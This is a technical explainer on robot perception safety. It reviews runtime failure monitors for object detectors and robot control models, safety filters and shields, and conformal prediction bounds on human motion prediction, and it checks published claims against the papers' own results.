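Protective clothing meant to make people more visible can make them harder for a detector to recognise. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, tested cars that brake automatically for pedestrians at night. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 didn't slow down at all when the pedestrian wore reflective strips, while a Subaru avoided a collision in all but one trial. IIHS's president calls the possibility that safety clothing has this effect "untenable".

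The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested the high-visibility clothing worn by roadside assistance workers. According to the summary in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Overall, the systems avoided 60% of the night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019. A rising average can therefore hide the fact that a particular system does not work for some group of people.

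A factory hall has no headlights, and its ceiling lamps usually stay on. But some depth cameras emit their own infrared light, and reflective strips could overexpose them in a similar way. A factory can test this before relying on such a system by having staff wear each type of workwear used on site and walk, kneel, lie down and keep still in front of the cameras while the arm is switched off. A few hundred short recordings could not demonstrate PL b, but they would probably reveal a suit or posture that the detector misses in every frame.

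## Monitors that predict a perception failure while the robot runs

A trial with staff in workwear can reveal that the detector always misses a particular suit, but only if somebody thinks to test that suit. A runtime monitor is software that warns when a running model's output is probably wrong, and it is meant to help with the cases nobody tested. Existing monitors catch many failures under conditions like those in their training data, but they do much worse on unfamiliar objects and scenes, where a factory needs them most.

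### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. It failed to flag the folded glove that was mistaken for a bracket in the earlier example.

Other scores use the model's features, the internal numbers that RoboART also compared. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of a new image $x$. One score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example $x_{(k)}$:

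$$s_{\text{near}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Another is the residual. Training features usually vary in far fewer directions than there are numbers in the list, so engineers find the main directions and measure how far the new image lies outside them:

$$s_{\text{res}}(x) = \lVert (I-P)(\phi(x)-\mu) \rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the training features and $P$ keeps only the part along the main directions.

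Suppose an image has two features and the training images lie at (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,5), so their only main direction is the diagonal. A new image at (3,5) lies 1.4 from its nearest neighbour and 1.4 off the diagonal, so both scores detect it. One at (9,9) lies 5.7 from its nearest neighbour, but its residual is zero because it is on the diagonal. The residual score would therefore miss an input that is an extreme version of something familiar.

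### A new input is not always a failure

All three scores estimate whether an input is unusual, but an engineer wants to know whether the model will get it wrong. The detector may find a worker in a pink jacket even if the worker looks unlike anyone in the training data. It may also miss a worker who is half hidden behind a rack in normal light, even if hundreds of training images look similar.

In the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues described earlier, the detector YOLOv8 found people in rain, snow or fog about as often as in ordinary photographs, so a monitor that warned about every snowy picture would have been pointless.

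They also tested whether novelty scores could pick out the ordinary photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed somebody. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a worse score to a random image with a missed person than to a random image in which the detector found everyone. The nearest-neighbour score reached 54.3% and the residual score 53.3%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted failure better on six kinds of unusual picture, such as cartoons and sketches, where they reached 68.9% and 66.2%.

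### Comparing a detector with a general vision model

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), on the detector's actual failures. It compares the features inside YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on a large collection of unlabeled images.

For each image, the monitor takes YOLOv8's features at three resolutions, which serve to find small, medium and large objects. DINO summarises the whole image in 768 numbers. Trained layers merge the three sets of detector features, combine them with information from DINO's summary, and compress the result to a list of 64 numbers, $e_{\text{det}}$. A separate network compresses DINO's summary to another 64, $e_{\text{gen}}$. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

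$$s = \frac{e_{\text{det}} \cdot e_{\text{gen}}}{\lVert e_{\text{det}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{gen}} \rVert}$$

The monitor accepts an image if $s$ is above 0.843 and rejects it otherwise.

To train it, the researchers ran YOLOv8 on 64,115 COCO images and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person, even a small figure in the background, and safe otherwise. They used 90% of the images to train the added layers and 10% to set the threshold, and left YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged. Training makes the two lists of numbers more similar for safe images and less similar for unsafe ones.

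If a strange image turned either list into noise, the monitor would almost certainly raise an alarm, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is typically within about 0.13 of zero, well below the threshold of 0.843. But the trained layers can also map a strange image close to something familiar, so an alarm is not guaranteed.

Another weakness in the training data is that the monitor was trained to recognize failures, and its threshold was set, on COCO training images that YOLOv8 had also been trained on. YOLOv8 probably missed fewer people in these images than it would in new ones.

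### How much the monitor helped

The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbour | Residual | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (COCO) | 64.3% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow or fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Handmade figures | 31.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
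| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of the six unusual kinds | 29.1% | 32.8% | 32.4% | 34.2% |

KGFP outperforms novelty scores by 19 points on ordinary photographs. On the unusual images, it leads the nearest-neighbour score by 1.4 points on average and does worse than it on handmade figures and sketches. The statement in the paper's abstract that KGFP outperforms novelty scores "by large margins" is therefore true only of ordinary photographs. The conclusion also gives a figure of 85% on new kinds of image as well, which the paper's results contradict.

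KGFP reached an AUROC of 80.3% on the unusual images, which gives the abstract some support. It ranks those images considerably better than the novelty scores do, and a different threshold might show more of that advantage. But a factory has to choose one threshold in advance, and the results in the table were obtained that way.

The comparison of angles also seems to matter less than the paper's emphasis suggests. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary classifier on the same features, recall was 83.7% on ordinary photographs and still 34.2% on the unusual ones. A classifier using only DINO's features reached 69.1% and 30.0%. Most of the gain on ordinary photographs therefore seems to come from combining the two models' features and training on real failures.

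### How many images the monitor rejects

A monitor can raise recall among accepted images simply by rejecting the hard ones, so the number of rejections matters. Zimmermann and colleagues set each threshold at a false positive rate of 5%. A false positive here is a false alarm, meaning that the monitor rejects an image in which the detector found everyone. The rate is the share of such images that it rejects:

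$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{safe images rejected}}{\text{all safe images}}$$

The 5% excludes rejected images in which the detector did miss someone, so two monitors with the same 5% can reject very different numbers of images. The paper doesn't report the total number of images rejected by any method.

The recall figures imply that the images KGFP rejects contain at least 24 of every 100 people in the ordinary photographs. YOLOv8 finds 64.3 of every 100 people overall and 84.5% of those in the accepted images. If the accepted images contain $N$ of the 100, then $0.845N$ cannot exceed 64.3, so $N$ is at most 76. For cartoons, the minimum in the rejected images is 32. The real numbers are probably higher, because a rejected image often also shows people whom the detector found. For the nearest-neighbour score on ordinary photographs, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1, which is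 little help in estimating how many images that score rejects.

The 5% false alarm rate also applies only to the images used to set the threshold. The researchers kept that threshold for cartoons and the other unusual pictures to imitate a real deployment, and the rate on those pictures could be much higher.

This test appears to use only COCO images that show people. A robot cell is empty for much of the day, and nobody has reported how often KGFP would raise an alarm over an empty floor.

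Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a camera that takes ten images per second, because it means an average of one false alarm every two seconds. In practice, false alarms would come in clusters because consecutive images are so similar, but a factory would still need a far lower rate. Checking fewer images would reduce the number of alarms and the computing load, since KGFP has to run DINO as well as the detector. The researchers suggest this for video but have not measured the delay. If the monitor checked one image per second, a person could walk 1.6 metres between checks.

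### Monitors for robot control models

A model that controls a robot can fail without overlooking any object, for example by closing the gripper a centimetre too far to the left. Monitors for these models predict whether the whole attempt will fail.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful attempts. This is practical, because nobody can collect an example of every way to drop a part. For its best score, a network learns to convert familiar camera features and joint positions into random noise. At run time, the monitor applies the network to the current observation $O$ and takes the squared length of the result:

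$$Z = O + f(O), \qquad s = \lVert Z \rVert^2$$

A long $Z$ indicates that the observation is unlike those in successful attempts. The researchers tested the monitor on four simulated tasks, including putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through some of these attempts. They also tested the monitor on a real two-armed robot folding a towel and wiping up a spill.

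Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful attempts not flagged, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever of several scores did best in each setting, so an engineer who had to pick one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

FAIL-Detect's alarms generally came before a successful attempt would have finished. STAC, an older method that compares successive movement plans, was much slower. With the square nut, successful attempts took 151 time steps on average, but STAC raised its alarms at step 352. It also had to generate 256 plans at each step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's best score.

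*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure monitor for vision-language-action models (VLAs) that is meant to work on tasks outside its training data. Each time the VLA plans a movement, a small network converts the model's internal features into a failure score, which takes less than a millisecond. The network was trained on both successful and failed attempts. For the real-robot test, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. They trained the monitor on ten tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this with five different splits.

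On new attempts at the ten familiar tasks, the AUROC was 86.8%. On the other three it was 64.2%, which is not much better than guessing. The drop was smaller in simulation, from 81.4% to 78.0%. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

### Later monitors and the same gap

Several 2026 papers build on SAFE. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They then added attempts made under altered conditions to SAFE's training data and to the data used to set its threshold. They measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that drops as missed failures or false alarms increase.

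| Monitor | π0 on a real robot | π0-FAST on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Training on altered conditions helped with both VLAs. But with π0, raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored higher than either monitor, partly because F1 does not count successful attempts that correctly raise no alarm. Constant alarms would have scored 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the attempts failed. A monitor that always raises an alarm is useless, but SAFE's much lower score means that it missed many failures.

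*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also tries to identify the type of failure, which could help a robot choose its response. One version identified the correct type in 54.3% of real-robot cases like those in training, but in only 21.7% of unseen cases, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Some high scores in this field come from a flaw in the tests. In the LIBERO simulator, a successful attempt ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one runs until time is up, so a monitor that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that two monitors had an AUROC of 100% when judged on whole attempts. To correct for this, the paper compares only the attempts still running at each moment. *SAFE* cuts all attempts at a task to the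 same length, which makes its figures more trustworthy.

### Whether the warning comes in time

People also watched the failed attempts in *SAFE* and marked when they would have stepped in. The monitor often raised its alarm before that point. In one simulated set, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step.

The robot had hardly moved when those first-step alarms went off, so the monitor can't have detected a mistake. More likely, it had learned which tasks or starting scenes tend to end in failure. That helps in deciding whether to begin an attempt, but it shows little about how quickly the monitor would react to a part slipping halfway through. *FailureSpot* (2026) addresses this by evaluating the monitor at every moment and comparing the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

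An alarm also has to leave time to brake. The VLA described earlier plans 0.4 seconds of movement at a time, so a monitor that reads its features gets nothing new until the next plan. If the arm moves at half a metre per second and the controller takes another 0.1 seconds to react, the arm can travel 25 centimetres after something goes wrong before it starts to brake. An alarm with that delay may still prevent a jam later in the cycle, but it is too late to keep the arm from hitting a hand 10 centimetres away.

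### A filter that changes the movement

Most monitors only raise an alarm, but a safety filter checks each proposed movement and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Older filters need measured positions and a mathematical model of the robot. A latent safety filter works from a neural network's internal features instead, so it can use camera images.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built one that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box". It rests on a calculation called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let $h(s)$ be the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. The value of a state $s$ is the worst margin that will occur from then on if the robot does its best to stay clear:

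$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. Suppose the arm is 8 centimetres from a bottle and must stay 3 away, so its present margin is 5. If it is moving so fast that even the hardest braking would bring it within 1 centimetre, the value is −2. The state is already unsafe although nothing has touched.

A trained network estimates this value for each proposed movement. If the estimate is too low, the filter generates alternatives and, from those it rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original. The researchers tested the filter only in simulation, with 50 scenes per task. The figures below are for the single filter that covers all the obstacles.

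| | Placing a block | Wiping a table |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions without filter | 76% | 84% |
| Collisions with filter, using camera images | 46% | 72% |
| Collisions with filter, given exact positions | 46% | 48% |
| Task success without filter | 100% | 62% |
| Task success with filter, using camera images | 40% | 6% |

The controller in this test was designed to ignore obstacles, so collision rates were high without a filter. The filter still let through many collisions and caused many tasks to fail. Perception errors were only part of the problem, since using exact positions did not change the collision rate when the robot placed a block.

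In a separate test, the researchers steered the arm towards an object that the filter had been told to avoid, and the arm hit unfamiliar objects more often than familiar ones. With objects from the filter's training, it hit the obstacle in 26% of placing attempts and 38% of wiping attempts. With a moka pot, a yellow book or a white box, the rates were 52% and 56%. The filter's features came from π0.5, whose broad training had probably included similar objects, so recognising them was apparently not enough to keep the collision rate down.

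Tabbara and colleagues also tested how well eleven vision-language models could detect from pictures whether the robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and correctly identified 95.2% of the harmless scenes. Another model detected 85.6% of the violations but correctly identified only 35.6% of the harmless scenes. Four of the eleven detected fewer than 2% of the violations.

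### Choosing the alarm threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures and gives more false alarms. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) adds that it gives earlier alarms, because the score crosses a lower threshold sooner.

A fixed threshold often works badly because the score changes in the course of a normal attempt. It might rise whenever the gripper closes, even if the grip is good. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains, such a threshold leads to false alarms or missed failures. FAIL-Detect and SAFE therefore use one that varies with time:

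$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful attempts at time $t$, and $h_t$ is a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of successful attempts raise an alarm. This works only if all attempts keep roughly the same schedule. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used a constant threshold because some real tasks varied too much in length. Its monitor also combines two scores and raises an alarm if either is too high, so if each score has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

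The false-alarm limit $\alpha$ holds only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded $\alpha$ in three of five test sets. Xu and colleagues found the same problem on their real robot. When they set thresholds on familiar attempts and then tested with a crumpled or green towel, some monitors flagged most attempts, including nearly all the successful ones. They note that these successes were often slow and jerky, and that engineers might reasonably count them as failures. Setting a new threshold for each situation helped, but this requires successful attempts in that situation, which a factory doesn't have when something unexpected happens.

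When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber justified ones. Suppose a cell makes 300 picks an hour and 3% of them fail. A monitor that catches 70% of the failures and raises an alarm in 5% of the good picks gives about 6 justified alarms an hour and 15 false ones. If each alarm stops the cell for 40 seconds, the cell loses 14 minutes an hour. With a higher threshold, the monitor might catch only 40% of the failures and raise an alarm in 1% of the good picks. It would then give about 4 justified alarms and 3 false ones an hour, and miss 5 failures.

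For damage and lost time, engineers can weigh the two errors directly. If a false alarm costs $C_f$, a missed failure costs $C_m$, and a stop prevents the failure, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above

$$p^* = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a false alarm takes 40 seconds and clearing a jam takes 10 minutes, stopping the robot saves time on average when the chance of failure is above about 6%. The monitor's score is usually not a probability, so engineers would first have to check how often attempts with a given score fail.

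This calculation should not include injuries. If the monitor is part of a safety function, the required performance level limits how many failures it can miss, regardless of how many false alarms result. The detector in the first section misses every crouching worker. If one such worker is near the arm every 500 hours, a monitor that caught 90% of those misses would cut dangerous failures from 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is still 200 times the upper limit for PL d.

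### What the robot should do after an alarm

*SAFE* lists stopping, backtracking and asking for help as possible responses to an alarm. The researchers tested none of these, because they let every attempt finish and compared the alarms with the videos afterwards. It is therefore unknown how many failures such alarms would prevent.

If the alarm means that the detector may have missed a person, the obvious response is to stop the robot, unless stopping would be dangerous, as with a trapped worker or a suspended load. Slowing down is less disruptive and can be enough while the doubt lasts. In the earlier separation example, halving the robot's speed reduced the required distance from 1.30 to 0.78 metres. But the robot would need another sensor to confirm that the person is at least that far away, because the alarm doesn't show where the person is.

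If the doubt is about the part, the robot can put it in a tray or go back and take another picture. Retracing its path is usually safer than finding a new one, since the arm has just passed through that space without hitting anything. Someone may have stepped in behind it, though, so the safeguard for people has to stay active during the retreat. Tabbara and colleagues report a related problem in which their filter sometimes steered the arm partly or wholly out of the camera's view and then lacked the information it needed.

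Asking a person for help, preferably through a screen outside the cell, makes sense when a second attempt would probably fail in the same way. A robot that could tell a slipped part from a blocked path could decide by itself whether to retry or ask for help. On new tasks, current monitors identify the type of failure barely better than chance, so a simple fixed rule is safer for now.

### When the monitor fails on the same input

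A monitor is also a trained model, so unfamiliar inputs can mislead both it and the model it checks. In Zimmermann and colleagues' results for cartoons, the detector had missed about four out of five people in the images that KGFP accepted. They write that KGFP's two lists of numbers diverge when an input is new to either YOLOv8 or DINO, but these results contradict their claim that this divergence "reliably flags unsafe images".

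Monitors that read the features of the model they watch are especially likely to miss what that model misses. If a worker's hand barely changes a VLA's features, SAFE has no signal to detect. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes depended on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images. Such a monitor might detect a dropped part but miss a person standing beside the arm.

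Another gap is that the training labels for policy monitors, like the benchmarks, record whether the task succeeded but not what the arm hit on the way. An attempt that completed the task but bruised someone's hand could therefore count as a success and be used to set the alarm threshold.

A factory can test whether the monitor shares the detector's blind spots by running the monitor on recordings in which the detector failed, such as those of workers kneeling or lying down, and counting how many raise an alarm. The recordings must not come from the monitor's training data. If the monitor misses most of these failures, it adds little protection for workers in those postures, however well it does on average.

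## Human motion prediction with a bound on dangerous failures

Even a good monitor lets some dangerous errors through. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) built a camera system and estimated how often this happens. The system predicts where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and puts a sphere of possible error around each one. The robot may move only if it can stop before reaching any sphere. They calculate at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the limit for PL d. But the calculation uses recordings of a single test person and depends heavily on assumptions about where people stand and how fast they move.

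### A shield that always has a way to stop

A program called the SARA shield permits or refuses each movement. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. In every control cycle, which lasts 4 milliseconds in the 2026 calculation, the shield takes the next small step of the planned movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre to it. It then computes the space the arm could occupy during the step and the braking, and the space the person could occupy in the same time. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre the shield approved in an earlier cycle.

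The robot starts at rest, and every step it takes comes with an approved way to stop, so by induction it always has one, whatever the planner requests. The shield therefore also works with a learned planner whose movements nobody knows in advance. The safety distance shrinks when the robot moves slowly, whereas a conventional safety zone is often sized for the longest braking distance.

The proof requires the shield to have measurements of the person's position. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues assume that the error and delay in measuring a person's pose have known upper limits, and that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. They used a motion-tracking system in their experiments. In *SaRA*, Schepp, Thumm and colleagues also tested the method, tracking markers on the person's body and assuming an error of 4 millimetres.

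Factory workers don't normally wear markers, and a learned pose estimator has no known maximum error. It might place an elbow half a metre from its true position. The 2026 system therefore replaces the fixed error limit with a sphere meant to contain the joint with a chosen probability.

### From camera images to spheres

In the main test, two cameras film the person from different directions. A network based on the detector YOLO26 locates 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is. The software combines the two views to locate the joints in 3D. A second network uses the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds at 25 images per second, to predict the next ten.

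The software puts a sphere around each predicted joint position and joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. It thickens the capsules to allow for the width of the arm, leg or torso. The shield then checks whether the robot could touch any capsule.

The usual alternative makes no prediction about what the person will do. In the velocity model that Schepp and colleagues use, a sphere around each joint grows at the highest speed a person is assumed to reach:

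$$r(t) = \delta + v_{\max}\,t$$

With a measurement error $\delta$ of 4 millimetres and a top speed of 2.0 metres per second, the sphere's radius is 20 centimetres after 0.1 seconds and 80 centimetres after 0.4. In their experiments, the robot took 0.187 seconds to brake on average and 0.528 at most. With a further delay of 0.01 seconds, the radius reaches 40 centimetres in the average case and 1.08 metres in the worst. The sphere is the same size whether the person is reaching for the robot or standing with folded arms. Predicting the person's motion can make it smaller, but only if we know how wrong the prediction may be.

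### Turning past errors into a radius

Conformal prediction obtains this information from held-out examples, called calibration cases, that the model didn't train on. For each case $i$, engineers compare the predicted position $\hat{y}_i$ with the true one $y_i$ and divide the error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, $\hat{\sigma}_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert}{\hat{\sigma}_i}$$

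They sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The radius for a new prediction is $\hat{q}\,\hat{\sigma}$.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases with scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.0, and the permitted miss rate is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so $\hat{q}$ is the eighth score, 1.9. If the model's uncertainty for a wrist is 5 centimetres, the sphere's radius is 1.9 × 5 = 9.5 centimetres.

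If the new case is like the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, which would put the wrist inside the sphere. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that this holds for any model, however poor, although a bad model produces larger spheres.

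Thumm, Frei and colleagues calibrated their spheres to 99.99%. This level requires at least 9,999 cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. A camera taking 25 images per second records 9,999 images in less than seven minutes, but successive images are nearly identical, so they contain far fewer than 9,999 different movements.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If workers knelt in one image out of 20,000 and the spheres missed them every time, the overall miss rate could still be below 0.01%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simplest form of the method for classifiers tends to give less than the promised coverage on hard groups of cases and more on easy ones.

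### Why an unfamiliar posture breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally defines as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. The cases needn't be independent, but the new case must not differ systematically from the calibration cases.

A worker kneeling under a conveyor differs from the calibration cases if nobody knelt during calibration. In the example with nine scores, suppose the model predicts kneeling people so badly that their scores are always around 6. The new score is then always the largest of the ten, and the sphere misses the wrist every time instead of 20% of the time. The formula can't be used to detect this, because it computes the radius before the true position is known.

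A change of person alone may weaken the guarantee slightly. The researchers used Human3.6M, a collection of recordings of actors doing everyday things such as walking, eating and phoning. They trained the models on five people, calibrated the spheres on half the recordings of a sixth, and tested them on a seventh. The spheres missed 0.016% of the true joint positions, against a target of 0.01%. The shortfall is small and may be chance, but the two actors were doing the same activities in the same studio, whereas a factory also differs in clothing, tools, lighting and posture.

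### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The system therefore tries to reject unfamiliar inputs before it uses them. It computes one novelty score for each camera image and another for the sequence of poses, with a method from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024). Training determines some combinations of a network's weights firmly and leaves others almost free. The score measures how strongly the output for a new input depends on the free ones:

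$$s(x) = \lVert (I - UU^\top)\,g(x) \rVert$$

Here $g(x)$ describes how the output changes with each weight, and $U$ contains the firmly determined directions. The projection is the same as in the residual score described earlier, but applied to the model's weights instead of its features. Storing 100 directions for a network with 10 million weights would take a billion numbers, so the method stores them in compressed form.

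Thumm, Frei and colleagues set the thresholds to reject about 10% of the calibration inputs. In separate tests, the image score distinguished Human3.6M images from pictures of tigers with an AUROC of 99.8%, and the movement score distinguished normal pose sequences from shuffled ones with an AUROC of 98.6%. Both tasks are far easier than telling a worker in a familiar posture from the same worker on one knee.

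On the Human3.6M test data, rejecting unfamiliar inputs made almost no difference to safety. It removed only two of the 436 predictions in which at least one joint left its sphere. The test person did nothing very unusual, so the scores could still be useful in a factory, but nobody has yet shown that they detect the postures that matter there.

The system also treats an image with no person in it as unfamiliar, because the researchers assume that exactly one person is always in view. If the model fails to detect that person, the system raises an alarm, whereas an ordinary detector would fail silently. But in a cell where nobody stands nearby for most of the day, the robot would keep stopping. And if two people are present and the model finds only one, the other gets no spheres and the missing-person check raises no alarm.

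### How long an old prediction lasts

The motion predictor needs 50 usable poses in a row. If 5% of images were rejected at random, 92% of predictions would have a gap in their input. The system therefore fills each gap with the pose that its last accepted prediction gives for that moment. To avoid continually predicting from its own predictions, it accepts a new prediction only after three consecutive images have passed the check. Until then, it uses the rest of the old prediction.

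That prediction covers ten images, or 0.4 seconds. A single rejected image uses up three of the ten, because the two images after it don't yet satisfy the rule. After ten images without a new prediction, the shield has no spheres left to check a movement against, and the robot should brake.

The spheres also grow as the old prediction runs out. For times beyond the last remaining sphere, the shield enlarges that sphere at 2.0 metres per second. If three predictions remain, covering 0.12 seconds, and the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the last sphere grows by 16 centimetres to cover the other 0.08 seconds. In this respect, the system gradually returns to the worst-case model.

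The researchers compared this rule with one that required all 50 poses to come from accepted images. Substitution reduced the share of time without enough accepted images by 24%, from 16.6% to 12.6%, while the average joint error rose by only 1.9%, to 55 millimetres. Even with substitution, the system had a valid new prediction only 74.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% under the stricter rule.

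These rates also give a rough estimate of how long the interruptions lasted. Requiring five accepted images in a row instead of three made every interruption one or two images longer and raised the share of time without enough accepted images by 0.89 percentage points, so there were between 0.45 and 0.89 interruptions per 100 images. Dividing 12.6 by these numbers gives an average length of 14 to 28 images, or about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, which is longer than the 0.4 seconds that an old prediction covers. Substituting an old prediction helps with brief glitches, but when a worker kneels for five seconds, the robot will stop if the system rejects the images, and the worker gets no help from the system if it accepts them.

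An old prediction can be wrong even within 0.4 seconds. Thumm, Frei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the spheres for reused predictions, though they expect these to resemble the calibration cases more than an unfamiliar input does. That is plausible if a reflection made the image unfamiliar, but less so if the person did something unexpected, because the same movement also makes the old prediction wrong. If a hand is predicted to stay on the table but moves off at 2.0 metres per second, it leaves a 28-centimetre sphere in 0.14 seconds.

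A more cautious design would switch to the worst-case model at the first rejected image and let the spheres grow from the last accepted pose. This would cover any movement up to the assumed top speed but cause more stops.

### Smaller spheres and a higher failure rate

The researchers compared four ways of setting the spheres. The first starts from the learned pose and expands the spheres at 2.0 metres per second, the speed given in ISO 13855. The second is their own method, which calibrates a separate factor for each joint at each moment. The third uses one common factor for all joints and moments. The fourth uses the model's uncertainty without calibration. The radii in the table are calculated from the published volumes.

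| Method | Median volume of a sphere | Median radius | Upper bound on PFH_D, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case growth | 0.686 m³ | 55 cm | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate factors | 0.090 m³ | 28 cm | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one common factor | 0.413 m³ | 46 cm | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No calibration | 0.011 m³ | 14 cm | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The researchers' spheres have about half the radius of the worst-case spheres, a typical reduction of 27 centimetres. Their volume is 7.6 times smaller, but that figure exaggerates the benefit because a robot's stopping distance depends on the radius. The bound on dangerous failures is also almost six times higher than with worst-case growth. A factory that has room for the extra 27 centimetres could use learned perception only to locate the person, without predicting what the person will do next.

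Without the calibration (last row), the spheres are half as wide, but the bound corresponds to a dangerous failure every 62 hours.

### Twelve million hours without a failure

The direct way to prove a failure rate is to run the system and count. If a system has worked for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is below $\lambda$ with confidence $C$ once

$$T \geq \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

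assuming a constant rate. For the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour and 95% confidence, this gives the 3 million hours mentioned earlier. For 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the 99.999% that Thumm, Frei and colleagues claim, it gives about 12 million hours, which is almost 1,400 years for one robot or 17 months for a thousand.

A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 15 million hours. Retraining the model would restart the count, because the new weights might fail more often than the old ones. The test would also need another safeguard to protect the people taking part.

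Ordinary laboratory testing falls far short of these numbers. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif describe a robot that hands parcels to a worker while three pose estimators locate the worker's joints. None of the three alone found every joint to within half a metre, but their merged results did in 1,100 labelled images of ten people, which the researchers call 100% reliability.

At the labelled rate of ten images per second, 1,100 images are less than two minutes of video. Even if all the images were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.27%. Bermuth and colleagues say a much longer test would be needed to show an average of at least three years between dangerous failures, the minimum for any performance level under the standard's simplified method. Three years between failures is a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range of PL a. Showing this rate with 95%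 confidence would take nine years without a dangerous failure.

### What replaces the hours

Thumm, Frei and colleagues avoid the long test by splitting a dangerous failure into two events. First, the prediction has to fail, meaning that at least one joint leaves its sphere (event $F$). Second, the robot has to touch the person although the shield had approved the movement (event $D$). If every joint stays inside its sphere, an approved movement can't lead to contact, so $D$ never happens without $F$. With $N_h$ control cycles per hour,

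$$\text{PFH}_D = N_h\,P(F)\,P(D \mid F)$$

At 4 milliseconds per cycle, $N_h$ is 900,000. This step converts a probability per prediction into a rate per hour. The nine-frame calculation for the Fraunhofer detector did not include this conversion.

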